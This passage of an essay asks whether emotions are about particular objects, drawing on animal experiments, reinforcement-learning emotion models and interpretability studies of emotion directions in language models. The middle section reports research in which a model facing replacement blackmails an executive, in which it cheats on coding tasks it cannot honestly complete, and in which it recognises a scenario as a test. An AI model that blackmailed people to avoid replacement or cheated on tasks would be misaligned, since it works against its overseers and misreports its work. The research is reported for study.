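In one test, the researchers moved 20 pairs of flies to an open arena. Masters and yoked flies both walked less than flies that had received no shocks, but they didn't differ from each other. This effect carried over to a new place, which Anderson and Adolphs would count as a sign of emotion, but it didn't depend on control. The effect that did depend on control appeared only in the box. The evidence for generalization and the evidence for appraisal therefore came from different effects of the same shocks, and neither effect clearly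 had an object.

An experiment on sheep could measure appraisal and object-directedness separately. Suppose a ewe eats from two troughs, each with its own blower and opening. Putting her muzzle into the opening stops the air at the left trough but not at the right. If she learns to use the left opening and gives up on the right, she has registered the difference in control. The experimenters then run the right-hand blower, turn it off, and measure how reluctant she is to eat from each trough, compared with a calm day.

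If she becomes equally reluctant to eat from both troughs, her loss of control has left her in a state that isn't about the right-hand blower in particular. If her reluctance increases mainly at the right-hand trough, her state may be about that blower. The experimenters would then have to frighten her with something unrelated, as in the test with the rats and the two prods, to check that fear doesn't just magnify a dislike she already had. Her use of the openings would show what she had registered about control, and her choice of trough would show whether the resulting state had a target.

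## Can a trained network have a state about something?

Researchers can record every internal value in an artificial system, change one and run the same situation again, whereas they can see little of what goes on inside a ewe that avoids one trough and eats from another. They have looked for emotions in reinforcement-learning agents and in language models. Reinforcement-learning agents learn about rewards much as the animal among the fruit trees does, and researchers usually define an agent's emotion as some quantity calculated from what it has learned. Language models learn to predict text, and researchers search inside them for emotion-like states that nobody designed.

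### Emotions calculated from rewards

A reinforcement-learning agent estimates how much future reward each action will bring in each situation, and uses its prediction errors to correct these estimates. Broekens (2018) proposes in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* that all emotions come from assessing such errors. The earlier paper *A reinforcement learning model of joy, distress, hope and fear* treats the expected future reward itself as hope when it is positive and fear when it is negative.

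Zhang, Broekens and Jokinen (2023), in *Modeling Cognitive-Affective Processes with Appraisal and Reinforcement Learning*, calculate four appraisal variables from these quantities:

- suddenness: how rarely the agent's action has led to this situation before
- goal relevance: how large the prediction error is, whether good or bad
- conduciveness: how good or bad the error is, on a scale from 0 to 1
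- power: how much better the agent's average option is than its worst one

Leaving out the discount that such agents apply to distant rewards, the formula for conduciveness is:

change = learning rate × (reward + value of the new situation − value expected before)

conduciveness = 0.5 + 0.5 × change, with the change limited to between −1 and 1

In one of Zhang and colleagues' stories, Tom loses his internet connection during an important online exam and has no idea how to fix it. In the simulation, the agent usually reaches a goal with a reward of 10, but 20 per cent of the time it lands in a problem state, where its only move leads to an error with a reward of −10. Before the problem appears, the agent's expected reward is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. Once it appears, the expected reward is −10, which is 16 lower. With a learning rate of 0.1, say, the change is −1.6, which the formula limits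 to −1. Conduciveness is therefore 0 and goal relevance is at its maximum of 1. Suddenness is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and power is 0 because there is only one move. Zhang and colleagues report these values for fear.

The four numbers describe a change in the agent's whole situation, and none of them identifies the internet connection. A flood in Tom's room could produce the same numbers. They don't always identify the emotion either. The story about despair, in which an exam unexpectedly ends early, gives 0.81, 1, 0 and 0. The stories about sadness and anxiety both give 0.2, 1, 0 and 0.

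Zhang and colleagues used a separate program to turn the numbers into names of emotions, and compared the results with people's judgements about the characters. When people had to match seven emotions to seven stories, the model explained 92 per cent of the variation in their choices. The numbers therefore capture something about how people reason about emotions. But the agent learned and acted without using them, so they could not have influenced its behaviour as fear would.

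*A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) describes agents that calculate six appraisals as they go, and these affect their behaviour. Two of the appraisals measure how close the agent is to its goal. Another, coping potential, measures perceived control, and an "anxiety" setting penalises the agent when perceived control is low. Such an agent should come to avoid the whole type of situation in which it has little control.

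### Fear of one particular future

Expected reward is a poor measure of fear because it averages good and bad outcomes. An agent with an even chance of winning or losing 10 expects 0, as does an agent with nothing at stake. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, in *Fear and Hope Emerge from Anticipation in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2016), avoid this by having the agent simulate possible futures and pick out the worst:

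fear = the lowest value, over all simulated future situations, of (probability of reaching it × change from what the agent expects)

Suppose an agent has a 10 per cent chance of falling into pit A, which would be 20 worse than it expects, and a 5 per cent chance of falling into pit B, which would be 30 worse. Multiplying each chance by how much worse the fall would be gives −2 for pit A and −1.5 for pit B, so the agent's fear is −2 and is about pit A. If someone fences off pit A, the fear shrinks to −1.5 and is now about pit B.

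Moerland and colleagues tested an agent on a grid with a slippery path along a cliff. When it simulated 100 futures of up to four steps, it detected the cliff from every distance tested, up to four squares. When it looked only two steps ahead, it sometimes missed the cliff from three or four squares away.

This fear is about a definite event, which the agent's program can identify. But the agent used other estimates to choose its moves, so its fear of the cliff did not affect how it treated the cliff. By Shargel's criterion, the fear therefore had no object. An agent that used the fear signal to choose its moves would be a better subject for the test.

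The survey *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017) describes another way to give fear an object. Salichs and Malfaz defined an agent's fear of a situation as the worst value it had ever recorded there, so that it would remember particular bad places. This record is closer to the defeated fly's memory of the winner than to an episode of fear, because it doesn't fade when the danger has passed.

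*Functional Emotion Modeling in Biomimetic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2025) proposes a design in which a state acquires its target gradually. When something threatens a reward, anger at first marks everything the agent is representing except the reward. Appraisal and attention then narrow the target. The design is only theoretical, but it suggests that an experimenter who tested the same anger early and late might get different answers about its target.

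### How to find an emotion in a language model

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and processes them through a series of layers. In each layer, a long list of numbers represents each token in its context. Researchers look for a pattern across these numbers, called a direction, that is strong when the text involves some concept and weak when it doesn't. They can then "steer" the model by adding the pattern to these numbers or subtracting it, and see what changes.

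Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, used 6,800 short descriptions of events. The people who experienced the events had named their emotions and rated 23 appraisal variables. The researchers asked models to infer the emotion, and found directions that predicted the appraisal ratings. In a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, they then removed what each appraisal's direction shared with the others and changed one appraisal at a time.

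Strengthening the direction for other-agency, the degree to which someone else caused the event, made the model answer "anger" more often, and weakening it made the model answer "guilt" more often. Strengthening the direction for pleasantness led to more answers of "joy" and "pride". These changes worked in the ninth of the model's 16 layers, but gave implausible results in earlier layers and had no effect in later ones. Tak and colleagues accept that the appraisals might accompany the emotions in the model without causing them.

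In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's language models. They had the model write 1,200 stories for each emotion without naming it. They then averaged the model's internal activity over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They also removed patterns that were common in unemotional text.

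The resulting directions responded to more than emotional words. In one test, a user wrote that he felt great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for help getting more. The direction for "terrified" was stronger when the dose was a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams than when an otherwise identical message gave it as 1,000. The model had evaluated the situation, not just the user's cheerful tone.

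Steering also changed what the model did. In one scenario, it played an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22 per cent of runs. Adding a little of the "desperate" direction raised this to 72 per cent, and adding the same amount of "calm" reduced it to zero. Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier version of the model in this scenario because the final version too often recognised it as a test. In another experiment, they gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. It cheated about 5 per cent of the time when they subtracted "desperate" and about 70 per cent when they added it. Some of the steered runs contained no visible sign of desperation.

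Similar directions exist in other models. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) repeats and extends the analysis in two small models that anyone can download. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering worked as expected in all nine models tested, including GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. But the reported measure is how active the target emotion became inside the model, which is weaker evidence than a change in what the model chooses.

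### Whose fear, and of what?

A novelist can describe a frightened sailor without being frightened. Likewise, a language model can represent that a character is afraid without being in a state that affects its own choices the way fear would. Even if it is in such a state, that state may not be about anything.

Tak and colleagues' results support only the first of these, the representation of someone else's emotion. The model answered questions about the person in the description, and the researchers didn't test whether changing an appraisal affected the model's own decisions. The same is true of the evidence from vision-language models, which process images as well as text. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports that directions found using images made a model more likely to name the matching emotion and, on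 average, less likely to name the others.

The blackmail and cheating experiments support the second, because the "desperate" direction changed what the model did in its role as the assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues call such states "functional emotions" and don't claim that the model feels them. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) objects that steering can influence a model simply because it uses emotion concepts to predict text. A desperate assistant in a story is more likely to resort to blackmail, so a model writing that assistant's words will produce blackmail more often. This explains well where the behaviour comes from, but it doesn't show that the state has no role in the model's choices, since the model acts by producing those words.

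The blackmail is directed at Kyle, but the desperation may not be. He is the person who can stop the replacement, so even a general desperation would lead the network to target him, just as a courting fly's general arousal leads it to pursue whichever moving dot it can see.

Sofroniew and colleagues found that a model linked emotions to the people who had them. They gave it 16 passages in which two people felt different emotions. When the text mentioned the first person again, that person's emotion became active again and the other's stayed weak. This doesn't show that the model also linked each emotion to its object, the thing the emotion was about. To show that, the researchers would need passages in which, for example, Anna fears the dog but not the horse, and would have to check whether her fear becomes active again when the text mentions the dog.

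Experiments on preference give better evidence that a model's state can be about something. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players. They then steered the model only at the tokens that described half of the activities. Adding the "blissful" direction raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. For comparison, being trusted with something important scored about 1,900 points higher than helping to defraud elderly people.

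In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) started from choices instead of emotion words. They had models choose between pairs of tasks, then looked for a direction that predicted how much the model preferred each task. In Gemma-3-27B, they added this direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. The model's probability of choosing a task rose from about 1 per cent when they strongly subtracted the direction from it to about 99 per cent when they strongly added it. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

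In these steering experiments, the researchers chose which option to attach the direction to, so the results show that the model *can* use an evaluation attached to one thing. Gilg and colleagues also have evidence that the model makes such attachments itself, because the direction predicted its preferences among new tasks without any steering. When they told a model that it adored cheese, tasks about cheese scored higher on the direction.

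This is the clearest evidence that a language model has an evaluative state about a particular thing. But the state is a preference, and it doesn't show that any fear has an object. Neither does the rat's preference for sugar once it has tired of pellets.

| Result | Represents someone's emotion | Affects the model's own choices | Tied to a particular object |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Changing appraisals changes the emotion inferred** | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
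| **An emotion returns when its owner is mentioned** | Yes | Not tested | No, tied to its owner |
| **"Desperate" increases blackmail and cheating** | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| **"Blissful" raises the scores of some activities** | Yes | Yes | Yes, but by the researchers |
| **The preference direction predicts and changes choices** | No | Yes | Yes, but it is a preference |

### The four primitives in a language model

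The evidence for scalability is good. Blackmail became more common as the researchers added more of the "desperate" direction. With anger, the kind of behavior changed too. A little extra anger made the model blackmail Kyle more often, but a lot made it expose his affair to the whole company, which left it with no leverage. This change is similar to the octopus's switch from camouflage to ink.

There is also good evidence of valence. The main difference among the 171 directions correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, since a much simpler analysis of emotion words might give a similar pattern. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) warns that a model could produce the same signal just by recognising a word such as "rejected". The opposite effects of "blissful" and "hostile" on choice are therefore better evidence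 of valence than this correlation. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) treats Sofroniew and colleagues' work as one of three recent claims to have found something that plays the role of valence in language models.

Generalization is easy to find, since many situations activate each direction and each direction affects many kinds of behaviour. The effects of emotional context can also carry over. When a user said that his marriage had been going badly, the "happy" direction was weaker during the next sentence, about an anniversary party, than when he said it had been going well. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) found that emotional context can alter some of a model's later decisions. But any abstract concept applies in many contexts, so generalization alone can't distinguish an emotion from the concept of one.

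Persistence is the hardest to judge. The emotion directions track whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and can fade when the text turns to something else. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a direction that stayed active even when a character wasn't expressing the emotion. When the talk was about a neutral topic, their best candidate identified a character's unexpressed emotion 39 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for guessing among 15 emotions. But in ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little discernible emotion, so it probably reflected quirks of the training examples.

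The model may still have persistent states. For each new token, it can use a process called attention to retrieve stored information about earlier tokens, and so reactivate the same emotion whenever it is relevant. Anderson and Adolphs require a state to outlast its stimulus but don't specify how it must do so. The P1 neurons that start a male fly's aggressive state don't stay active for long either.

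A more serious difficulty is that the threatening email stays in the model's context, so a model that keeps acting desperate may just be responding to the email again and again. Similarly, a mouse that could still see the hawk would not be showing persistence. Researchers could let the model read the email and write a few neutral paragraphs, then block its access to the email. If its choices still differed from those of a model that had never read the email, some effect of the email would have lasted after the email itself was gone.

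Developers can also build in emotional states that persist. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) describes agents that keep a separate record of their emotional state and update it at each turn of a conversation. After a hostile exchange, these agents recovered gradually, and their state depended on how they had reached it. Agents that worked out their emotional state afresh at each turn showed neither effect. But such a record may be a single mood-like quantity, which persists without being about anything.

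### Two programs that delete files

The target-specific test needs two things that the model has equal reason to distrust, only one of which caused its present state. Suppose a language model manages a company's files with two clean-up programs, Heron and Plover, which have identical descriptions. Early in the session, Plover permanently destroys a folder. The model does routine work until activation along its "afraid" direction returns to the usual level. Then Heron destroys an equally important folder. The next job requires both programs, and the researchers count how often the model backs up the files before running each one. In half of the sessions, the programs swap roles.

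The researchers then repeat the last part of the session, holding the "afraid" direction at its calm level at every token. They should not subtract a fixed amount everywhere, because that would preserve any difference between Heron and Plover. They also should not change it only where the text mentions Heron, as in the preference experiments, because that would create the link they are looking for.

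In a third condition, the model calms down after both accidents, and then something unrelated, such as a report of a fire in the building, alarms it. The invented numbers below show the pattern a state directed at Heron would produce.

| | Backups before Heron, per 100 runs | Backups before Plover, per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Just after Heron's accident** | 80 | 50 |
| **The same, with fear held at its calm level** | 40 | 40 |
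| **Calm again, then alarmed by the fire** | 65 | 65 |

Fear adds 40 backups for Heron and 10 for Plover, so the target-specific effect is 30. If the model had simply concluded that Heron was the worse program, it would still make more backups for Heron in the second row. If a general fear magnified a small existing difference, Heron would also have more backups in the third row.

A fourth condition could separate the model's own state from its representation of someone else's. The model would edit a story about a clerk who is terrified of Heron and then run both programs itself. If it made no extra backups, representing the clerk's fear would not be enough to change its behaviour.

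Researchers could run all of this on models they can download. Gilg and colleagues have already steered choices between two options in one such model, and the methods for finding emotion directions work in others. Keeping the task mundane would make the model less likely to recognise it as a test.

### Why full access helps, and where it stops helping

The equivalent experiments on flies and rats are difficult because researchers can't return an animal to an earlier state. They have to compare a fly whose neurons they silenced with a different fly, or with the same fly on another day. With a model, they can save the session just after Heron's accident and continue it a thousand times, changing only the strength of one direction in its activations. They can also check that the accident and the fire alarmed the model equally, without relying on the behaviour they are trying to explain.

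Access also allows an experiment that would be close to impossible in an animal. Tak and colleagues copied internal activity from one description into the model's processing of another, and the model often then inferred the emotion that fit the first description. Researchers could do the same with two sessions, one in which Heron had the last accident and one in which Plover did. If copying a small part of the activity made the model wary of Plover instead of Heron, without changing how alarmed it was overall, that part would probably contain the link between the fear and its object.

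As with the mouse and the hawk, finding the link would not show whether it was part of the fear or only part of the model's knowledge about programs. But researchers could learn how closely the link and the fear are connected, for instance whether the link disappears when the fear does.

If the model treated Heron and Plover alike, the result would be hard to interpret. The model might have no directed fear, or the researchers might have held the wrong thing at its calm level. *Functional Emotion Without Character* points out that methods based on directions can miss patterns that are spread out or depend on context. Asking the model which program it was wary of would provide another kind of evidence, but only if its answers were reliable.

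It may also be unclear whose fear the researchers have found. Harmless tasks normally scored higher than harmful ones on Gilg and colleagues' preference direction, but the order reversed when they instructed the model to play an evil character. The direction seems to follow whichever character the model is playing. *Functional Emotion Without Character* therefore asks for evidence that a state tracks the system's own history and circumstances, beyond what the emotion concepts in human writing would explain. Sofroniew and colleagues' work offers a hint of such evidence. During a long programming session, the "desperate" direction rose when the model noted that it had used 501,000 tokens of its limited allowance and still had work to do. But people write about running out of time and money, and the model could have learned the reaction from that writing.

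Researchers could extend the two-program test to address this. After Heron's accident, they would tell the model to play a different character who knows about both accidents but doesn't care about the files. If the special wariness of Heron disappeared, it was probably part of the first character. If it survived, and still depended on the strength of the "afraid" direction, it would be harder to dismiss as part of the role.

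## Does the criterion depend on verbal report?

The tests proposed so far measure differences in what a creature does, such as which prod a rat buries, which trough a ewe avoids or which program a language model guards its files against. Suppose a rat passes by mainly burying the prod that caused its present fear. A sceptic could still object that this shows only which thing the rat is responding to, not what the rat takes it to be. A frightened man can say that he is afraid of "the dog that went for me yesterday", but the rat can't say anything, so perhaps nobody can find out what its fear is about.

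Some philosophers argue that a creature without language can't have thoughts about anything definite. This is a claim about animals' minds, not just about our evidence of what they think, so it needs its own argument.

### Superman and Clark Kent

If Superman is in the building, so is Clark Kent, because they are the same man. Yet Superman's enemy Lex Luthor might fear Superman without fearing Clark, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Transitive Verbs* points out. Philosophers call emotion reports opaque because replacing one name with another name for the same thing can turn a true report into a false one.

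Someone who wants to say what Lex fears must therefore say how Lex thinks of the man, as well as which man he is. The same seems to apply to the rat. The prod that shocked it is also the object on the left-hand wall and the shiniest thing in the cage. All three descriptions fit the same object, so the rat's burying it doesn't show which description matters to the rat.

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a similar problem about dogs in his *Philosophical Investigations*. He asked why we say a dog is afraid his master will beat him, but not that the dog is afraid his master will beat him tomorrow. He thought a dog could believe that his master was at the door, but wondered what it would take for the dog to believe that his master would come the day after tomorrow. He could imagine an animal being angry, frightened or happy, but not hopeful, because he thought only creatures with a language could hope.

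The dog's fear still has an object, since the dog is afraid of a beating. But Wittgenstein also gave people's answers a special role in settling what they have in mind. In one of his examples, a man in pain hears someone tuning a piano nearby and says, "It'll soon stop." He could mean the pain or the tuning, and his face and posture may not show which. Wittgenstein wrote of a similar case, "If you want to know whom he meant, ask him." If a dog with a sore paw whines while someone tunes a piano, we can't ask it which one it is whining about.

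Donald Davidson argued for a stronger conclusion in his 1982 essay "Rational Animals", which the reading guide *Donald Davidson* treats as a possible defence of Wittgenstein's remark about the beating. As Roskies (2015) explains in *Davidson on Believers*, the argument is that beliefs, desires and fears that something is the case require language, which animals lack, so animals have no such states. One of Davidson's reasons is that these states have definite content, which he thinks only language can express. In his example, a dog has chased a cat up an oak that is also the tallest tree in the street. It is hard to see what the dog could do to show that it thinks the cat is in the oak rather than in the tallest tree.

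Roskies considers another of Davidson's arguments stronger. Davidson holds that a creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of belief, and that having this concept requires language. In some places he seems to mean that the creature must understand that its beliefs may be false. If he is right, a dog that can't grasp that it might be mistaken about a man has no beliefs about him, and so can't be afraid *that* he will hit it.

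### Coarse content is still content

Roskies replies that Davidson would credit a silent person with beliefs because of what the person did, and that animals do many of the same things. Even if speech is the best evidence of thought, it need not be the only evidence. A rash is evidence of Lyme disease, although some people with the disease have no rash and many rashes have other causes. She also argues that, on each of several interpretations of "the concept of a belief", studies of children and animals count against one of Davidson's premises. The premises are all true only if the phrase changes meaning partway through the argument, and then the conclusion doesn't follow.

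Davidson's argument may not apply to the simplest fears. In *Attitudes Towards Objects*, Grzankowski (2016) distinguishes a man's fear that running with the bulls will get him killed from his fear of bulls. The content of the first fear could be true, but it makes no sense to ask whether "bulls" is true. Grzankowski thinks that fearing a thing involves a mental representation more like a name than a sentence. If so, a dog could fear a man without having a sentence-like thought about him. This account fits less well with the view that to fear something is to ascribe danger to it, since it can be true or false that a man is dangerous. It also doesn't remove the problem of opacity, because Lex's fear of Superman is a fear of a person, and he can have it without fearing Clark Kent.

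Grzankowski's discussion of Lex suggests a better answer to the problem of opacity. Lex will avoid the *Daily Planet*, the newspaper where Clark Kent works, if he believes that Superman is there, but he has no reason to stay away if he believes that Clark is there. An observer could therefore detect the difference between the two descriptions from where Lex goes, without asking him.

Experimenters can use the same idea with animals. Suppose a vet in a white coat gives a dog a painful injection, and the dog now shrinks from her. It might be afraid of her, of anyone in a white coat, or of anyone it meets in the treatment room. The experimenters could test its reactions to three people:

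| What the dog fears | The vet in a jumper, in the park | A stranger in a white coat, in the park | A stranger in a jumper, in the treatment room |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The vet herself** | Shrinks back | Relaxed | Relaxed |
| **Anyone in a white coat** | Relaxed | Shrinks back | Relaxed |
| **Anyone in the treatment room** | Relaxed | Relaxed | Shrinks back |

A dog that fears white coats is in much the same position as Lex, because it fears the vet when she wears her coat but not when she doesn't. Its fear also has a type-wide effect, so by Shargel's criterion it isn't about the vet in particular. In his experiments on burying, Treit ran simple tests of this kind by moving the prod or changing its brightness.

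Such tests will never give us an English sentence that captures the dog's fear exactly. "Vet" names a profession, and the dog presumably knows nothing about professions. But human fears can be just as imprecise. A woman who lies awake listening to a noise in the attic is afraid of whatever is making it, even if she doesn't know whether it is a burglar or a squirrel.

It is harder to test whether a dog fears a beating tomorrow. A dog that is beaten every Tuesday may cower on Tuesday mornings, but this shows only that it becomes afraid on Tuesdays. To show that it fears Tuesday's beating on Monday, it would have to do something on Monday that made sense only because of the beating, such as slipping out of the house for the night. Kret, Massen and de Waal (2022), in *My Fear Is Not, and Never Will Be, Your Fear*, mention research suggesting that some animals plan for the future, though other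 scientists are sceptical. Experiments could therefore partly settle how far ahead an animal can fear something. But it is hard to imagine any behaviour that would show, without words, that a mother was afraid her daughter would regret her marriage in ten years' time.

### What is the state for?

When behaviour fits several descriptions of what a state is about, the state's history might rule some of them out. According to theories like Prinz's, a frog's strike at a pellet is a mistake because the state behind it evolved to detect food. Learning can also provide this history, as when a rat learns that one prod hurts. But philosophers disagree about whether history determines what a state is for.

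Adolphs and Andler argue that nobody can say what a state is for without knowing how it arose, whether by evolution, learning or engineering. They therefore accept that a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person, formed by chance this moment, would have no emotions, even though its heart would race at the sight of a bear and it would say that it was afraid. None of its states would have a past that could explain what they were for. They add that the duplicate might soon develop emotions once it began to interact with the world.

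In his comment on their article, Andrea Scarantino objects that they use "function" in two ways. It can mean what a state currently contributes to a creature's abilities, or the past benefits that explain why selection favoured the state. The aliens in their thought experiment infer emotions from what creatures do now. The duplicate can do everything the original can, so it has emotions if current abilities are enough. It has none if only past selection counts, but then the aliens can't discover what an emotion is for by observing current behaviour. Scarantino recommends using current roles, since these are what explain behaviour and are much easier to discover than evolutionary history.

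Adolphs and Andler reply that scientists need both. Without some history, scientists could not tell a malfunction from a state working as it should. They give the example of a laboratory rat that has learned to fear a signal for shock. Its fear does not help it survive in the experiment, but we can call the state fear because the same state helped the rat's ancestors survive in the wild. They also point out that real animals, unlike the duplicate, have histories, and that what an emotion does now is usually a good guide to what it did in the past.

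This is a reasonable defence of their method, but it doesn't show that the duplicate has no emotions. Suppose the duplicate were a copy of the man in the park, made just after the dog lunged at him. It would keep further from that dog than from similar ones, and this difference might shrink as the duplicate calmed down. It would then pass the target-specific test, although the dog had never lunged at it. Anyone who denies that the duplicate is afraid of the dog has to explain why a past that makes no difference to its behaviour should determine whether it is afraid.

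Even if history does fix content, evolution can at most supply the formal object. Natural selection may have made fear a response to danger, but only the animal's own past could connect its fear to a particular dog or prod. Similarly, evolution may explain why the light-activated male flies have a capacity for aggression, but it can't connect that aggression to a particular opponent. An individual's past may not be enough either. In the two-prod experiment, both prods have shocked the rat, and only its present behaviour can show whether its fear is about one more than the other.

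Language models are closer to the duplicate than animals are. Researchers could write a false record of Heron's accident into a session, and the model would process it exactly as it would a true one. The model still has a history, because training shaped its responses, and Adolphs and Andler accept that an engineered history can give a robot's emotions a function. The model has never encountered Heron, but the man who believed a false rumour about a savage dog had never encountered the dog either, and his fear was still about it.

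### Does fear require the concept of fear?

Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion poses a different problem, because it may imply that other animals have no emotions. Birch (2023) explains in *Emotionless animals?* that, on this theory, a charging bear, a racing heart and a cold sweat don't amount to fear until the brain classifies the situation as one of fear. A creature that lacks the concept of fear therefore can't be afraid, according to the theory.

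Barrett doesn't think emotion concepts always require language, but she doubts that any other species can form such abstract concepts. Fleeing a bear, hesitating before going on stage and freezing at an email about a job application involve different sights, sounds and actions. She thinks they all count as fear because of their shared significance in social life, which includes expectations about how people should respond to threats. Birch compares the concept of fear with the concept of money, which covers coins, notes, plastic cards and numbers on a screen. Children learn such concepts with the help of words.

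She tries to soften the conclusion by saying that an animal's fear is real for human observers but not necessarily for the animal. Birch finds this unconvincing. He takes an emotion to be something its subject experiences, so a mouse that we classify as afraid isn't really afraid unless it feels fear. If it feels fear only because we classify it that way, then its feelings depend on what happens in our minds. Human feelings clearly don't work like that, and there is no reason to think a mouse's do.

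Birch suggests changing the theory to treat emotion concepts more like concepts of smells. Samples of lavender share something we can smell, although it is hard to specify and very different molecules can smell alike. Training also changes how things smell to a person, as it does for a professional perfumer. Episodes of fear might likewise share patterns of brain activity that a creature could learn to recognise from the inside. If so, animals could have emotion concepts of their own, though these might not match ours, just as a dog may not sort smells into vanilla and lavender.

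Kret and colleagues reply to Barrett by distinguishing emotions from feelings. They use "emotion" for changes in the body and brain that prepare an animal to act, and "feeling" for the way the mind represents those changes. Because research like Barrett's relies mainly on what people report, they think her theory is mostly about feelings. This would allow animals to have emotions, but only in a sense of the word that Barrett rejects. Birch's reply is better because he accepts that concepts shape emotions and questions only whether the concepts must be so abstract. He doesn't claim that the evidence favours his version, and thinks Barrett's could still be true.

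Either way, requiring concepts for emotion has little bearing on whether a state has an object. Birch points out that even on Barrett's version, an animal without emotion concepts can have experiences that feel good or bad. A rat that passed the two-prod test might then have an unpleasant state that was about one prod but didn't count as fear. Barrett's theory would give us a reason not to call that state an emotion, but no reason to deny that it had an object.

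### How reliable are people's reports?

Mendl, Neville and Paul (2022), in *Bridging the Gap*, note that researchers usually treat people's reports as the gold standard for measuring emotion, although the reports are indirect and fallible. Some animal tests also depend on these reports. The judgement-bias test used on the shaken honeybees came from the finding that people who report feeling bad tend to interpret ambiguous things pessimistically. Using a sign like this in animals assumes first that it reliably accompanies the feelings people report, and second that the same link holds in the other species. Mendl and colleagues think the second assumption is less plausible for species more distantly related to us.

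The target-specific test depends less on human reports, because it doesn't assume that a rat shows fear in the same way as a person. To call the rat's state fear, researchers would still need other evidence, such as the kind of situation that causes the state.

Verbal reports are also less reliable than the name "gold standard" suggests. Kret and colleagues observe that many people see a therapist to find out what they feel, and that people often say "I'm fine" to be polite. Relying on speech has led to serious mistakes. People once believed that newborn babies had no feelings, and surgeons operated on them without anaesthetic.

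People can be wrong about an emotion's object as well as its nature. In the experiment in the soundproofed room, students' sadness about a past event seems to have lowered their ratings of their whole lives unless they could blame the room for their sadness. But when Wittgenstein's man with the piano says that he meant the tuning, it is hard to see how he could be sincere and mistaken. Wittgenstein asks whether the man is observing a connection between his words and the piano or making one by his answer, and suggests that both may be true.

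What a person says about their anger is evidence of what it is about, but doesn't settle the matter. A man may sincerely say that he is angry with his secretary, and later realise that he would have shouted at anyone who came through the door. What he would have done counts against what he said. This weakens the sceptic's objection considerably, because a rat's lack of words matters less if words aren't decisive even for people.

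Researchers could check verbal reports against behavior in people. After a dog lunged at them, volunteers would say whether they were afraid of that dog or of dogs in general, and the researchers would then measure how far they stayed from it and from similar dogs. If volunteers who named the one dog kept more extra distance from it than the other volunteers did, the two measures would support each other. If not, at least one would be a poor measure of what fear is about.

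### Asking a language model

Unlike a rat, a language model can answer questions, but its answers may only be good guesses at what a person would say. After Heron's accident, the model would probably say that it was wary of Heron, but so would anyone who had read the record of the session. The model learned to write from human text, in which people often distrust whatever has just harmed them. A failure to report an emotion is no more informative, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes showed no sign of desperation when the "desperate" direction made it cheat.

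Researchers could test the model's answer by giving the same record to a second model and asking it which program the first one was wary of. If the second model's answer predicted the first model's behaviour as well as the first model's own report did, there would be no reason to think that the report drew on anything beyond the record.

A stricter test would change the model's state without changing the record. The proposed experiment copies activity from a session in which Plover had the last accident into one in which Heron did. If this makes the model warier of Plover, even though the record still describes Heron's accident as the more recent, researchers could extend the experiment by asking the model which program it is wary of.

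If the model names Plover, its report depends on its internal state. If it names Heron, it is probably working out its answer from the text. The copied activity might simply make the model more likely to say "Plover", so the researchers should also ask unrelated questions, such as which program has the shorter name. A model that answered these correctly and still said it was wary of Plover would have passed a test that nobody could carry out on a person. We can therefore test a model's reports more thoroughly than a person's, although we have less initial reason to trust them.

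### What behaviour, recordings and words can each show

Recordings of brain or network activity are most useful when behaviour has no direction, as when a mouse freezes in place, or when the only sign that an animal has registered a loss of control is the reaction we are trying to explain.

Brain measurements can't replace observations of behaviour. Adolphs and Andler compare studying a brain without looking at the world around it to trying to work out the purpose of a computer-game microprocessor just by measuring its circuits. A pattern in a rat's brain is about a particular prod only if it is connected to that prod in the right way.

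| Question | Behaviour | Internal recording | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Does the state affect responses to one thing more than to a similar thing?** | Can answer it | Useful as a check | Not needed |
| **How does the creature pick that thing out?** | Can narrow it down | Could narrow it further | Helpful, but not needed for simple cases |
| **Has the creature registered a loss of control?** | Can give good evidence | Needed if the only behavioural evidence is the reaction to be explained | Not needed |
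| **What is a motionless animal afraid of?** | Tells us little | Needed, along with tests that show what the activity is about | Not needed |
| **Is the state about something abstract or in the distant future?** | Can test only simple cases | Unclear | May be needed |

Language may be necessary in the last row for two reasons. Without it, researchers may have no way to discover that a creature fears something ten years away. The creature may also need language to have such a fear in the first place. A man couldn't be ashamed of a spelling mistake if there were no written language, however good researchers were at finding out what he felt. He wouldn't need language to fear a dog standing in front of him.
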